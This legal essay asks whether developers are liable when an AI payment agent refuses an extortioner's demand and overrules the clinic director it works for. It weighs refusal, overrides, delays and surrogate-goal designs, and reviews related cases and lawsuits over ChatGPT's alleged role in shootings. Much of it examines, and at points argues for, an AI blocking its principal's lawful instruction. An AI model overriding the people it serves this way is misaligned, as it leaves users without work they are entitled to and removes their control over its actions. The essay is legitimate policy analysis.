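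Under the Directive, a product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts consider how the maker presented the product, how people could reasonably be expected to use it, and the needs of the group it was meant for. A refusal policy would therefore be harder to defend for a developer that sold its agent to hospitals as an emergency tool than for one that sold it to pay routine invoices.

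The Directive is more restrictive about which losses count. Only human beings can claim, so the clinic can't. They can recover for death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm, for damage to property they don't use exclusively for work, and for the destruction or corruption of data they don't use professionally. The extortioner published the patients' records but didn't destroy them, and under the Directive's preamble, financial loss or an invasion of privacy is not enough in itself. A patient who developed a diagnosed depression after the leak might have a claim, but the other patients would have to rely on other laws.

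The Directive clearly covers the hostage's injury, and it makes claims against software companies easier to prove. A court can order the company to disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume that the product was defective or caused the harm, provided the claimant shows that this is likely. Article 13 deals separately with harm to which someone else's act also contributed.

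### What would an ordinary buyer expect?

American courts use two main tests for a design defect. Under the consumer-expectations test, a design is defective if the product doesn't perform as safely as an ordinary consumer would expect. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) explains that the plaintiffs in *Raine v. OpenAI*, a wrongful death suit over a 16-year-old, make this kind of argument about ChatGPT.

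An ordinary clinic would expect payment software to pay whoever the clinic tells it to. But that expectation is about obedience more than safety, and some buyers might feel safer with an agent that criminals can't pressure. The patients probably have no expectations about the software. In *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), California's highest court limited the test to cases where everyday experience tells people how safely a product should perform, and hardly anyone has such experience of an AI dealing with an extortioner.

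The developer's advertising could give buyers clearer expectations. If the developer promised that the director would always make the final decision, an agent that overruled the director would fall short of what almost any buyer expected. If the developer advertised an agent that never pays criminals, the clinic should have expected the refusal.

### Would a user override have been safer?

Under the risk-utility test, a court weighs a design's risks against its benefits. Many states require the claimant to identify a reasonable alternative design, one that was feasible when the developer sold the product and would have reduced the risk at an acceptable cost. The obvious alternative here is an override that lets the director order the agent to pay.

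In the clinic case, the override would have saved the patients $2 million. But under the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability, it isn't enough that an alternative design would have protected the claimant if it would also have introduced other dangers that are as great or greater. An override could do that by attracting more extortioners.

In the invented figures used earlier, a clinic that pays has a 10% chance of being attacked each year, and one that refuses has a 3% chance. Publication follows 20% of payments and 80% of refusals. Suppose also that a director who pays only half the time attracts as many attacks as one who always pays, because half of $200,000 is still an excellent return on an attack that costs little.

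| Design | Yearly chance of attack | Expected harm to patients per year | Expected ransom per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No override | 3% | $48,000 | $0 |
| Override that extortioners don't know about, always used | 3% | $12,000 | $6,000 |
| Override that extortioners know about, always used | 10% | $40,000 | $20,000 |
| Override that extortioners know about, used half the time | 10% | $100,000 | $10,000 |

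A secret override would be by far the best design, but it is hard to keep a feature secret when thousands of customers need to know how to use it. Once extortioners find out, the result depends on how often directors pay. If they always pay, the clinic fares the same as any other that pays ransoms. If they pay only half the time, patients are worse off than if directors always paid or never paid, because the clinic attracts as many attacks as one that always pays but still refuses half of the demands.

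So the claimant can't win just by showing that an override would have worked this time. But the developer has to show that its policy reduces attacks, and the record from kidnapping and ransomware gives little support for a fall from 10% to 3%. The result may depend on who has the burden of proof. Under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), once a California claimant shows that the design caused the injury, the maker must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. In a state where the claimant must prove that an alternative design was better, the same uncertainty favours the developer, so the same agent could be defective in California but not there.

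### Referral to a person, or a delay

A developer could instead have the agent pass each threat to a trained person who isn't under the same pressure as the director. That person could check whether the extortioner has the records and whether he has kept his word before. This safeguard is cheap and familiar, so a developer would struggle to call it unreasonable, particularly for threats to someone's life.

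A claimant will find it harder to show that referring the decision to a reviewer would have helped the particular victim, because the better an alternative deters extortion, the less likely it is to have prevented the claimant's loss. A reviewer who approves most payments encourages extortionists much as an override does, while one who approves one payment in ten discourages them more but would probably have refused this one too.

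A delay would let the director pay after, say, 72 hours. Delays work well against robbers, who can't wait for a time lock to open. An extortioner who has already copied the records can easily wait three days, so a delay would do little to deter him. It would still give the clinic time to contact the police, get legal advice and warn its patients.

In the hostage variant, a delay may deter a kidnapper who expects the police to find him. But if he sets a six-hour deadline, a 72-hour delay is no better for the hostage than a refusal. A developer could set different delays for different threats, although a short delay for threats to life gives extortioners a reason to threaten lives.

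### Could a surrogate goal draw threats away?

The most ambitious alternative is a surrogate goal, something harmless that the agent treats as just as important as what its user cares about. For example, the agent might treat the publication of 5,000 invented patient records as just as bad as the publication of the real ones. An extortioner could then threaten to publish the invented records. If the agent refused and he went ahead, nobody would be hurt.

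Oesterheld and colleagues tried to give language-model agents surrogate goals. In their experiments, the surrogate goal was to stop the threatener from burning his own money. They wanted the agent to give in to a threat to burn $100 exactly as often as to a threat to spend $100 on harming its user.

They compared four methods:

- **Prompting:** the model receives an explanation of the surrogate goal and instructions to adopt it.
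- **Fine-tuning:** the researchers train the model further on examples, so that it responds to surrogate threats as it would to ordinary ones.
- **Three separate prompts:** a model first decides whether a message contains a surrogate threat, then rewrites it as the equivalent ordinary threat, and finally responds to the rewritten version without seeing the original.
- **Three prompts with a trained translator:** the process is the same, but a fine-tuned model does the rewriting.

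The researchers wrote 101 scenarios with GPT-4's help, each with an ordinary threat, a surrogate threat with the same downside for the threatener, and a pointless threat. They sampled 20 responses per scenario to estimate how often a model would give in. Fine-tuning matched the responses to ordinary threats most closely, the three-prompt method came a close second, and simple prompting did much worse.

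They also checked for side effects, using 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn but nobody was making a threat. An agent that cared too much about its surrogate goal might waste resources campaigning against an art installation that burns banknotes. The three-prompt method changed behaviour by at most about 1% to 5%, depending on the model, and fine-tuning changed it by about 9%. Simple prompting changed it by a little over 5% when models reasoned step by step and by more than 10% when they didn't, which the researchers thought would be unacceptable in most circumstances.

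Simple prompting also lowered some models' scores on general tests of ability. Claude 3 Opus's scores fell sharply, apparently because it refused to answer more often, but GPT-4's did not. Fine-tuning and the three-prompt method had little or no effect on these scores. The researchers favoured the three-prompt method, though with GPT-3.5 it produced usable responses for only 55 of the 101 scenarios because the model refused to rewrite so many threats.

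These results show that developers can make a model respond to harmless threats as if they were real. The experiments tested only the agent's side of the exchange, so they don't show that threateners would switch to harmless threats. The models could only give in or refuse, whereas a real agent could also negotiate or call the police.

A surrogate goal is also a poor fit for an agent that never pays. The extortioner gains nothing from threatening such an agent with either set of records, so he has no reason to prefer the invented ones. To draw threats away from the real records, the agent would sometimes have to pay. The clinic's software might then spend $200,000 to stop someone from publishing a list of imaginary people, which the clinic could reasonably call a defect. Baumann argues that a surrogate goal should make threats neither more nor less attractive, but this one would make them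 much more attractive because anyone could make the same threat without breaking into the clinic's network.

Baumann's *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* describes two further obstacles. First, a threatener may know something about his own costs that makes the original target more attractive. The developer could compensate by making the surrogate a more tempting target, but that weakens the user's bargaining position. Second, the agent has to convince threateners that it cares about the surrogate. People usually judge what others care about by their actions, and an agent that ignores the surrogate except when threatened gives them little evidence. In the clinic case, the extortioner also knows that the director cares about the real patients.

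A court in 2026 would probably not accept a surrogate goal as a reasonable alternative design for a clinic's payment agent. The idea may become more practical if threateners are AI systems that can inspect another agent's goals, a possibility Baumann also raises.

### Would paying have prevented the harm?

Even if the design was defective, the claimant must show that a better design would probably have prevented the harm. Suppose an override would have led to payment. On the invented figures, the extortioner publishes the records after 80 out of 100 refusals and 20 out of 100 payments. If paying never makes publication more likely, it would have prevented 60 of the 80 publications that followed a refusal, or 75%. That meets the usual civil standard of more likely than not.

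In general, payment would have prevented a share (*p* − *q*)/*p* of the publications that follow refusals, where *p* and *q* are again the chances of publication after a refusal and after a payment. This share is more than half only if *q* is less than half of *p*. If the extortioner always publishes after a refusal and still publishes 60% of the time after a payment, the share is 40%, so the claim fails even though paying would have greatly reduced the patients' expected loss. Because many gangs break their promises, it is harder to hold a developer liable for refusing to pay them.

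The same arithmetic makes a referral a weak basis for a claim. If there was only a 10% chance that the reviewer would have approved the payment, and a 75% chance that payment would then have worked, a referral had a 7.5% chance of saving the patients. The question of whether the extortioner's crime ends the developer's liability arises only after this one.

### Losses that are only financial

Courts in the United States generally don't award damages in product liability or negligence for purely economic loss, meaning financial loss that doesn't result from injury to a person or damage to their property. One worry is that a single mistake could make a company liable to an almost unlimited number of people. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), California's highest court applied the rule to businesses that lost customers when a huge gas leak nearby drove thousands of residents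 from their homes.

Each patient's $400 loss is probably of this kind. Some patients might also claim for distress or loss of privacy, but courts are cautious about those claims too. Mondaq reports that in December 2025 a federal court dismissed addiction claims against the gambling company DraftKings because New York law requires physical injury for product liability. Under that requirement, the developer could cause 5,000 patients to lose $2 million in total and owe them nothing in product liability.

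The hostage doesn't have this problem and, at least in Florida, doesn't need to have bought the agent. The state's highest court extended strict product liability to foreseeable bystanders in 1976, and a developer that sells a refusal policy for use against kidnappers can foresee that a hostage might be hurt.

The refusal saved the clinic $200,000, which must be subtracted from its losses. If it later paid the patients $300,000 to settle their claims, the refusal would have cost it $100,000, plus any lost business. Because this loss is purely financial, the clinic would normally have to recover it under its contract with the developer.

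### Failure to warn

A developer may also be liable for failing to warn customers about its refusal policy, even if the policy itself was reasonable. The clinic would have to show that it would have acted differently if warned, for example by keeping a second bank account. The US District Court for the Middle District of Florida explained in *Garcia* that a claimant who already knew about the danger, or who didn't read the warning, can't blame the injury on a lack of warning. The clinic's claim would therefore fail if the director had read the policy in the manual.

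Courts can accept a failure-to-warn claim more easily than a claim that would force the agent to pay threateners. A policy of refusal has to be publicized to deter threats, so warning customers about it doesn't undermine deterrence. But a hostage who never saw the warning could reasonably argue that it was no substitute for a safer design.

### The duty to follow instructions

The clinic could argue that the developer broke its contract by supplying software that disobeyed the director. A decision about an English bank supports this argument. In 2018, criminals tricked Fiona Philipp and her husband into telling Barclays to transfer £700,000 to accounts in the United Arab Emirates. She later argued that the bank should have refused if it had reasonable grounds to believe she was being defrauded.

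The UK Supreme Court unanimously rejected this argument in *Philipp (Respondent) v Barclays Bank UK PLC (Appellant)* (2023). If the account is in credit and the instruction is clear, the bank must carry it out promptly unless the contract provides otherwise, and refusing would be a breach. The bank does not have to consider whether the payment is wise or risky. The court added that whether banks should reimburse victims of such fraud was a question of social policy for regulators, the government and Parliament.

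If a bank had to follow Mrs Philipp's instructions even though she had been deceived, the clinic can argue that its agent should follow a director who knows what he is paying for. The developer's reply that refusal benefits society also looks weaker, since the court left such judgements to public authorities.

But the ruling is about the contract between a bank and a customer with a current account, and the developer isn't a bank. Even a bank can agree on different terms. If the developer's contract clearly provides that the agent won't meet demands backed by threats, the director has no contractual right to make it pay. If the developer promised in the contract that the agent will carry out all payment instructions, the refusal is a breach, even if the developer believes that refusing deters threats. If the contract covers neither, a court would have to decide what the parties must have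 intended. Most people buy payment software to make payments, which would favor the director.

Under the ruling, a bank must also make inquiries if it has reasonable grounds to believe that someone giving instructions on a customer's behalf is defrauding the customer. Guildhall Chambers' *Philipp v Barclays Bank plc* (2023) quotes the court's explanation that a bank's duty of care also matters when an instruction is unclear or leaves the bank a choice. An agent could therefore reasonably pause to confirm that a message came from the director and not from the extortioner. Once the director has confirmed it, the agent no longer has this reason to refuse.

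Even if the clinic proves breach of contract, it may recover little money. Software contracts often exclude indirect losses or limit damages to the fees paid over the previous year. If the agent cost $30,000 a year, such a limit could reduce a $100,000 claim to $30,000. In England, courts can refuse to enforce an unreasonable limit in a company's standard terms, and a business can't exclude liability for death or injury that its negligence causes. Because the patients and the hostage didn't sign the contract, they normally aren't bound by its limits and usually can't enforce its promises.

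### When paying would be illegal

All these claims assume that the clinic could have paid lawfully. If the payment was illegal, refusing was the only lawful response, and a court is very unlikely to hold that the agent should have broken the law. Agency law likewise requires people who act for others to follow lawful instructions but not unlawful ones.

Sanctions are the most common obstacle. The US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control, which enforces American sanctions, warned in a 2021 advisory that it can penalise people who pay ransoms to sanctioned groups even if they didn't know whom they were paying. It normally expects to reject applications for permission to pay, but treats prompt reporting to the police as a reason for leniency. Since 2022, Britain has also been able to impose civil penalties without proof of knowledge. In the hostage variant, it is also a crime in Britain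 to hand over money with reasonable cause to suspect that it may fund terrorism.

The law bars some public bodies from paying ransoms. A 2021 North Carolina law forbids state agencies and local governments from paying, or even communicating with, criminals who encrypt their data and demand a ransom to unlock it. Its wording doesn't clearly cover a gang that only steals data. A 2022 Florida law forbids state agencies, counties and municipalities from complying with ransomware demands, including demands to prevent publication of data. A clinic run by a Florida county could therefore have no claim that its agent should have paid, though a private clinic might. In July 2025, the British government announced plans to ban payments by public bodies, including the National Health Service, and by operators of critical infrastructure.

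These laws justify refusing only the payments they forbid. Instead of never paying, the agent could follow a narrower rule and hold every ransom payment until a lawyer had checked it against the sanctions lists and any local ban. The check wouldn't remove all the risk, because an anonymous extortioner may turn out to be on a list. But a developer that blocked a lawful payment meant to save a hostage couldn't defend itself by arguing that a different payment might have been illegal.

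## Does the threatener's crime end the developer's liability?

Suppose the clinic could lawfully have paid, and paying would probably have kept the records private. The developer can still argue that a criminal chose to publish them, so the criminal alone is liable. This argument treats the crime as a superseding cause, which is a later event that ends an earlier person's liability. Deliberate crimes used to be the standard example. The defence is now much weaker in American law and nearly useless under the new European rules. It also suits this developer badly, because the risk of a refusal policy is that someone carries out the threat. The developer would do better to argue that refusing wasn't careless.

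### Factual cause

Before a court considers the threatener's crime, it has to decide whether the developer's conduct was a factual cause of the harm. The but-for test applies to the particular wrongful conduct that the claimant identifies, and the claimant generally has to show a likelihood of more than 50% that the harm would not have happened without that conduct (Robertson, 2009).

A claim can succeed or fail depending on which conduct it is based on. On the invented figures used earlier, paying would have prevented 75% of the publications that follow a refusal, so a claim based on the refusal passes the test. But suppose refusing was reasonable, and the developer's only mistake was to let the agent wait a day before telling the director. If earlier notice would have given the director a 60% chance of paying through another bank, it would have had only a 45% chance of protecting the patients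 from publication (0.6 × 0.75), so a claim based on the delay fails.

The extortioner's crime is also a but-for cause, but a harm can have many such causes. Courts use a further test, traditionally called proximate cause, to decide which contributors to a harm are liable for it. Superseding cause is part of this test.

### The older rule and its exceptions

*Intervening Wrongdoing in Tort* (Goldberg and Zipursky, 2009) illustrates the older approach with a train driver who carelessly fails to sound the horn. A careless motorist then bumps the car in front onto the tracks, and the train kills the man inside it. Even if the horn would have saved him, a court looking for a single "final cause" would have held only the motorist liable. An extortioner who publishes records on purpose is an even clearer final cause, so under this approach the patients would have had no claim against the developer.

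The 1965 negligence volume of the Restatement (Second) of Torts kept the rule for deliberate crimes but added large exceptions. Under section 448, a crime is a superseding cause even if someone's carelessness created the opportunity for it, unless that person realised, or should have realised, that such an opportunity might arise and that somebody might take it. Under section 449, a crime doesn't prevent liability if its likelihood is "the hazard or one of the hazards" that makes the conduct careless. For example, a security firm that forgets to lock a warehouse can't escape liability by pointing to the burglar, because the lock was meant to keep burglars out.

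Both exceptions fit the clinic case. A developer that writes a rule about threats obviously realises that people make them and that some will carry them out. If adopting the policy was careless, it was careless because threateners may carry out their threats after a refusal. The developer therefore can't avoid liability under either section by pointing to the extortioner's crime.

### The modern test, and an objection to it

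The Restatement (Third) no longer has a special rule for crimes. Under section 19, conduct can be careless because it "foreseeably combines with or permits" someone else's wrongdoing. Under section 34, a person whose carelessness combines with another's independent act is liable only for harms resulting from the risks that made the conduct careless.

Goldberg and Zipursky illustrate this with two variations on the train example. In the first, a carmaker's defective car stalls on the tracks, and a train driver deliberately hits it although he has plenty of time to stop. In the second, a sinkhole opens without warning and swallows the stalled car. The carmaker isn't liable for the death in either version, because neither a murderous train driver nor a sinkhole is among the risks that make it careless to sell cars that stall.

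This test does little to help the developer in the hostage variant, because the risk of refusing a hostage-taker is that he will injure the hostage, and he did. It would help if the threatener did something quite different from what he had threatened. Suppose an extortioner who had threatened only to publish records lost his temper at the refusal, drove to the clinic and shot a nurse. The risk of a shooting isn't what makes it careless to ignore a threat about data, so the developer would probably not be liable for her injuries.

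Goldberg and Zipursky object that these sections describe the law as the drafters would like it to be. Read literally, the sections could make a man liable for co-signing a car loan for a friend he knew was prone to road rage. A fertiliser company could be liable to the victims of terrorists who turned its product into a bomb. Courts have mostly refused to go this far. They have rejected claims against banks that lent money to bad drivers, and the highest courts of New York and Illinois rejected shooting victims' claims against gun makers over their marketing. When someone leaves the keys in a car and a thief drives it into a stranger, about twice as many states bar the stranger's claim against the owner as allow it.

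According to Goldberg and Zipursky, when courts hold someone liable for another person's wrong, they rely on a narrower ground than increased risk. One example is negligent entrustment, under which a person who controls a dangerous object, usually a car or a gun, must not let someone they know to be incompetent use it. The duty depends on control, so in most states a person who sells the car outright no longer has that duty.

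This is a more promising argument for the developer than superseding cause, because the developer gave the extortioner nothing. But the emphasis on control can also count against the developer. If it hosts the agent and could release the money within minutes, it still has the control that usually brings responsibility. If the clinic instead runs the agent on its own computers and the developer can no longer change it, the developer resembles someone who has sold a car.

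It is hard to predict which approach a court would take. According to Abraham and White (2025), courts have never reconciled at least half a dozen doctrines about successive wrongdoers, including the rules on enabling a later wrong.

### Foreseeing a crime is not the same as being careless

Most defendants in these cases say they couldn't have predicted the crime. That would sound absurd from a developer whose product exists partly to deal with extortioners, particularly when this extortioner announced the crime in advance. The developer also couldn't defend itself by saying it had never heard of this clinic's patients, because courts usually ask only whether the general kind of harm was foreseeable.

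People often foresee harm from reasonable conduct. A bank that fits a time lock to its safe knows that a frustrated robber may one day hit a cashier. Fitting the lock isn't careless for that reason alone, because carelessness also depends on how likely and how serious the harm is, what the conduct achieves, and how hard the risk would be to avoid. If refusing was reasonable on this test, it wasn't negligent, and the court doesn't need to decide whether the extortioner's crime was a superseding cause that ends liability.

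The developer would need evidence for this defence. In the earlier example of 1,000 clinics, refusing reduced injuries to hostages only if hostage-takings fell by more than three-quarters. Showing such a fall would be a good answer to a charge of carelessness, but merely assuming some deterrent effect would not. The record from kidnapping and ransomware wouldn't supply the missing evidence.

The defence also covers only the refusal. If the agent hid the threat from the director, or the developer had promised an override that didn't work, a court could find those failures careless even if it thought the refusal policy sensible. These failures are dangerous because they could leave nobody able to stop the threatener in time, so under section 449 his crime would not excuse them.

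### Two jealous husbands

Courts in Hawaii and Alaska reached opposite results in cases about provoking a violent man, partly because they differed on whether the provocation was careless.

The Hawaii Supreme Court's *Touchette v. Ganal* (1996) arose from a shooting and an arson in August 1991. Mabel Ganal had begun an affair with David Touchette and moved out of the house she shared with her husband, Orlando. One night Orlando shot her parents dead, then drove to a house where he knew David had stayed, blocked the doors and set it on fire. David was out, but the fire killed his brother Michael and Michael's two infant children, and severely burned Michael's wife, Wendy.

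Wendy Touchette sued Mabel, alleging that Mabel had taunted and humiliated her own husband by flaunting the affair, and that she knew or should have known he might kill someone. The trial judge dismissed the claim, but the Hawaii Supreme Court revived it. As Volokh explains, the court held that Mabel had a duty not to create an unreasonable risk of harm to others through her husband's conduct. It based this duty on what she herself had allegedly done, and rejected the idea that a wife must control her husband. Mabel's home insurer paid a six-figure settlement, so no jury decided whether she had been careless.

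In the Alaska Supreme Court's *Hurn v. Greenway* (2013), Simone Greenway danced suggestively with her friend Carrie Randall-Evans and teased Carrie's husband, Jeffrey Evans, who had often threatened Carrie. He left the room, came back with a pistol, and shot everyone inside, killing Carrie, and then killed himself. The father of Carrie's two children sued Greenway on their behalf.

The court ruled for Greenway without a trial. It held that a shooting spree was a "highly extraordinary" response to teasing, even from a man Carrie feared would kill her. It added that a duty not to provoke violent people would be too harsh even if the violence was foreseeable, because victims of abuse could then be liable for what their abusers did to others. It also regarded the dance as an act of resistance, since Evans had just asked the women what they would do if somebody came through the door after them.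 The court mentioned *Touchette* only in a footnote, where it described the allegations as more severe. Volokh thinks the court's reasoning would have justified the opposite result in *Touchette*, which seems right.

The part of *Hurn* about foreseeability doesn't help the developer, because it isn't extraordinary for an extortioner to carry out his threat. The part about resistance is more useful, and Volokh suggests two ways to fit it into negligence law. A court could hold that nonviolent resistance to an abuser is never unreasonable, because requiring the victim to avoid it would be too great an affront to the victim's dignity. Or it could make an exception to the ordinary duty of care, because the law shouldn't enforce criminals' wishes. The dignity argument would protect a clinic director who defied the extortioner, but a software company that nobody has threatened can hardly claim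 it. The developer would need the exception, which is close to the rule from the robbery cases that nobody has a duty to give in.

The hostage wouldn't have an easy claim under *Touchette* either. Mabel's alleged taunts were acts, while an agent that politely declines to pay has arguably done nothing, so the hostage would have to rely on the developer's act of blocking the director. If the agent mocked the hostage-taker, its conduct would be closer to what Mabel allegedly did.

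The Alaska court also listed the kinds of act that can make someone liable for another person's crime under section 302B of the Restatement (Second), and two of them could apply to a developer. One is defeating a protection the victim had set up. The court discussed a California case about a woman whose husband was a convicted child molester. She assured parents that nothing would happen to their children at her pool, then went out and left him in charge. By lying to the parents, she defeated their protection. A developer that promises clinics the director can always pay, though the agent will refuse, does something comparable, because a clinic that believes the promise won't open a second account.

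The other is going ahead despite knowing of unusual conditions that make a crime very likely. The Restatement's example is a railway that knows strikers are trying to wreck its trains but runs them as normal without guarding the tracks. The Alaska court stressed that the danger was already obvious when the railway decided to run the trains. A developer writing a policy years in advance isn't in that position, but one that takes a call from the director while a hostage has six hours left, and does nothing, is much closer to it.

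### The European rule

In the European Union, a hostage who sues over a defective product avoids most of this argument. Under Article 13 of the 2024 directive on defective products, a third party's act or omission that contributes to the damage does not reduce or exclude the producer's liability. The preamble gives the example of a hacker who exploits a cybersecurity weakness in a product. If the weakness made the product less safe than people were entitled to expect, the producer owes the injured person full compensation despite the hacker's crime.

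The hostage-taker's crime is also a third party's act, so it would not reduce what the developer owes. The clinic's failure to keep another way of paying would not reduce it either, because the clinic is a third party in relation to the hostage. Only the fault of the injured person, or of someone that person is responsible for, can reduce the compensation, and a hostage is unlikely to be at fault.

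Article 13 applies only once the hostage has shown that the agent was defective and that the defect helped cause the injury. The developer can still argue that an agent that refuses hostage-takers is as safe as the public is entitled to expect. This argument is much like the American one that refusing wasn't careless, but a developer can lose it even if it took every reasonable care.

Under the directive, national law decides whether a producer that has paid compensation can recover it from others who caused the damage. The developer could normally sue the hostage-taker, and might be able to claim a contribution from the clinic if the clinic was also legally at fault. A claim against someone the police have never identified is worth almost nothing. So in practice the European rule makes the producer, rather than the victim, bear the risk that the criminal has disappeared or has no money.

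### Who pays the threatener's share in the United States?

American states disagree about this. A jury that finds several people at fault usually assigns each a percentage of the fault. States differ on whether each person pays only that percentage or can be made to pay the rest as well, and on whether a jury should compare carelessness with a deliberate crime at all.

Suppose the hostage's damages total $1 million, with $400,000 for medical bills and lost wages and $600,000 for pain and suffering. The jury assigns 80% of the fault to the hostage-taker and 20% to the developer, and the hostage-taker pays nothing.

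| Rule | Developer pays | Hostage goes without |
|---|---|---|
| Each party pays only its own share | $200,000 | $800,000 |
| California: full liability for financial losses, own share of pain and suffering | $520,000 | $480,000 |
| The careless party is liable for everything | $1,000,000 | $0 |

California has used the mixed rule since voters approved it in 1986. In *Weidenfeller v. Star & Garter* (1991), an appeals court applied it to an assault in a bar's car park. The jury had put 75% of the fault on the attacker, 20% on the bar and 5% on the victim, and the court held that the bar owed only its 20% share of the damages for pain and suffering.

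Hawaii's highest court reached the opposite conclusion in *Mr. & Mrs. Doe Parents No. 1 v. State, Department of Education* (2002). A teacher had molested two girls, and the state's education department had been negligent. The trial judge divided the liability between them, but the higher court held the department liable for the full damages. Tennessee's highest court reached a similar result in *Turner v. Jordan* (1997), after a psychiatric patient attacked a nurse. The court held that fault shouldn't be divided between a negligent psychiatrist and a deliberately violent patient when the violence was the foreseeable risk the negligence created.

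In 1997 Florida's highest court refused to let a shop with poor security reduce its liability by assigning part of the fault to the gunman who had shot a customer in its car park. The legislature reversed this rule in 2023 for owners and operators of property, so juries in those cases must now consider the criminal's fault. Because the change concerns property, it doesn't clearly cover software developers.

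The argument for full liability is that a developer that expected to pay only 5% of the damages would have little reason to improve its agent. Jurors will put most of the fault on a kidnapper, and the worse the crime, the smaller the share left for anyone who should have guarded against it. The argument against full liability is that a company slightly at fault could have to pay for a stranger's atrocity. The Restatement's volume on apportionment makes the careless party pay the criminal's share too, but only if it is liable for failing to protect the victim from that specific kind of wrong. That rule would better fit a developer that broke a promise to pass on threats to life than one that only adopted a policy of not paying threateners.

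Full liability would also give threateners more leverage, as the Illinois court warned in *Boyd*.

Victims often sue someone other than the criminal because the criminal has no assets to collect. In *Hurn*, Jeffrey Evans's estate accepted an $800,000 judgment in a settlement but had no assets to pay it. States also differ on whether a jury can assign a percentage of fault to an unidentified person. Where it can, and each party pays only its own share, the developer owes nothing extra when the extortioner is anonymous, and the victim is left without nearly all of the damages.

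### Suits over crimes by AI users

News reports up to early December 2026 describe no ruling on whether a user's crime ends an AI company's liability for harm to others. The question is pending in several courts.

The three suits over the Florida State University shooting, which killed two people, are about what ChatGPT told the gunman. CampusIDNews' *OpenAI facing lawsuits following Florida State dining hall shooting* reports that one family alleges ChatGPT advised him on weapons and ammunition and told him when and where he would find the most victims. OpenAI replied that the chatbot gave factual answers widely available online and didn't encourage harm. It has also denied that ChatGPT is a product, argued that chatbots aren't liable for the criminal use of factual information, as Field reported, and said it couldn't have known what the gunman planned (Curley 2026, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT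 Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*).

In February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people at Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and the resulting lawsuits are partly about a failure to act. The claimants allege that about eight months before the shooting, OpenAI's systems flagged her account for planning an attack (The Straits Times, *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting*, 2026). They also allege that OpenAI's safety team recommended telling the police, but that the company's leaders overruled the team and closed the account, after which she opened another. OpenAI disputes some of these claims and filed dozens of motions to dismiss in September (Weichel, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*, 2026). On 3 December the judge ruled on whether to keep the chat logs secret and ordered the release of most of them, but did not decide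 whether OpenAI was liable (CityNews, *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations*, 2026).

Stein-Erik Soelberg, a Connecticut man, killed his mother and himself after months of conversations with ChatGPT. The complaint for the mother calls her "an innocent third party who never used ChatGPT" (quoted by Collins, O'Brien and Ortutay, 2025), and a hostage might describe their relationship to the clinic's agent in the same way. In April 2026, a federal judge refused to halt a related suit over the deaths, but he decided only that a separate case in a state court didn't make it redundant (Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026)). In *Garcia*, the Florida judge did find a plausible duty of care, but the user there had killed himself, so the case involved no crime against anyone else.

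Claimants in most of these suits say that an AI helped a criminal, whereas the agent in the clinic case refused a criminal's demand. This difference matters most for incentives. If courts hold companies liable when their chatbots help plan a murder, companies have a reason to prevent such help, and murderers gain nothing from the rule. Holding developers liable when their agents refuse a ransom would give them a reason to build agents that pay, which would greatly benefit extortioners.

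However, the harm was easier to foresee in the clinic case, which favors holding the developer liable. OpenAI can at least argue that it couldn't tell a future gunman from someone curious about guns, whereas the clinic's agent had received a written threat with a deadline.

If courts accept that a user's crime ends the company's liability even when the AI helped him, the clinic's developer would have a strong precedent, since its agent didn't help the threatener. If they reject the defence, the developer could still argue that the policy reason for liability doesn't apply to refusals. The Tumbler Ridge suits could matter more to the developer than the other suits. If a company that knows about a planned attack must warn somebody, a developer whose agent receives a threat to a hostage's life would find it hard to explain why the agent told nobody, even if the agent was right not to pay.

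## What have victims recovered when organisations refused to pay extortioners?

Data extortion is the real situation closest to the clinic case. Organisations have refused to pay, gangs have published the records, and the people named in them have sued. Some have recovered large sums, but mostly by arguing that weak security let the gang in. Patients of one American hospital group also sued over the refusal itself, and the group settled, apparently before any judge had decided whether refusing could be a legal wrong.

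### Lehigh Valley Health Network

On 6 February 2023, Lehigh Valley Health Network, a not-for-profit hospital group in Pennsylvania, discovered that the gang BlackCat (also known as ALPHV) had broken into its network. The gang had stolen photographs of cancer patients, naked from the waist up, which staff had taken for radiation treatment. It demanded more than $5 million, and the hospital group refused. Insurance Journal (2024) reports that BlackCat publicly threatened on 4 March to publish the photographs, then did so, uploaded more on 10 March, and promished further leaks every week until it was paid.

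One patient, known in court as Jane Doe, learned from a phone call that the hospital group had such photographs of her and that they were online. Her complaint says that the executive who called apologised and, "with a chuckle", offered her two years of credit monitoring. She filed a class action on 13 March, claiming negligence, breach of contract and invasion of privacy. The case settled without any admission of wrongdoing, as Dissent (2023), the pseudonymous editor of a data breach news site, had predicted in the post *Lawsuit filed against Lehigh Valley Health Network*.

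### Was refusing to pay a legal wrong?

*Class Action Claims Lehigh Valley Health Network Lost Control of Patient Data* (2023) summarises Doe's complaint against the hospital group. Doe alleged that the theft was the direct result of the group's failure to take reasonable precautions. Doe also accused the group of putting its finances before its patients by refusing to pay, and of making a "knowing, reckless, and willful" decision to let the hackers post the photographs. Doe sought punitive damages, which are awarded on top of compensation to punish the defendant, on the grounds that the group had knowingly allowed this to happen.

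She then gave notice on 4 April of a more unusual request, a court order making the hospital group pay the ransom so that the gang would take her photographs down, according to Times News' *LVHN ransomware attack affected almost 2,800 patients*. The HIPAA Journal's *Patient No Longer Seeking Injunction to Force Healthcare Provider to Pay Ransom* reports that the federal judge told her lawyers to show that a court could force someone to "comply with an illegal act or pay an illegal ransom". She withdrew the request on 18 April, so he never ruled on it. His question also left open whether a court would order a legal ransom payment, and American law doesn't generally forbid paying ransoms.

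In May the hospital group asked the court to dismiss the whole case. It argued that its refusal "cannot give rise to a claim", because Doe could not identify any duty to pay a Russian gang against the advice of law enforcement. The lawyer Mark Rasch was a little more sympathetic to Doe in Security Boulevard's *Failure to Pay Ransom* (2023). He wrote that if a company refuses to pay $200 and other people lose millions, one could call the refusal unreasonable and therefore negligent. He thought the theory was "a stretch, but possible", and said the claimant would have to show that the thieves would have kept their word.

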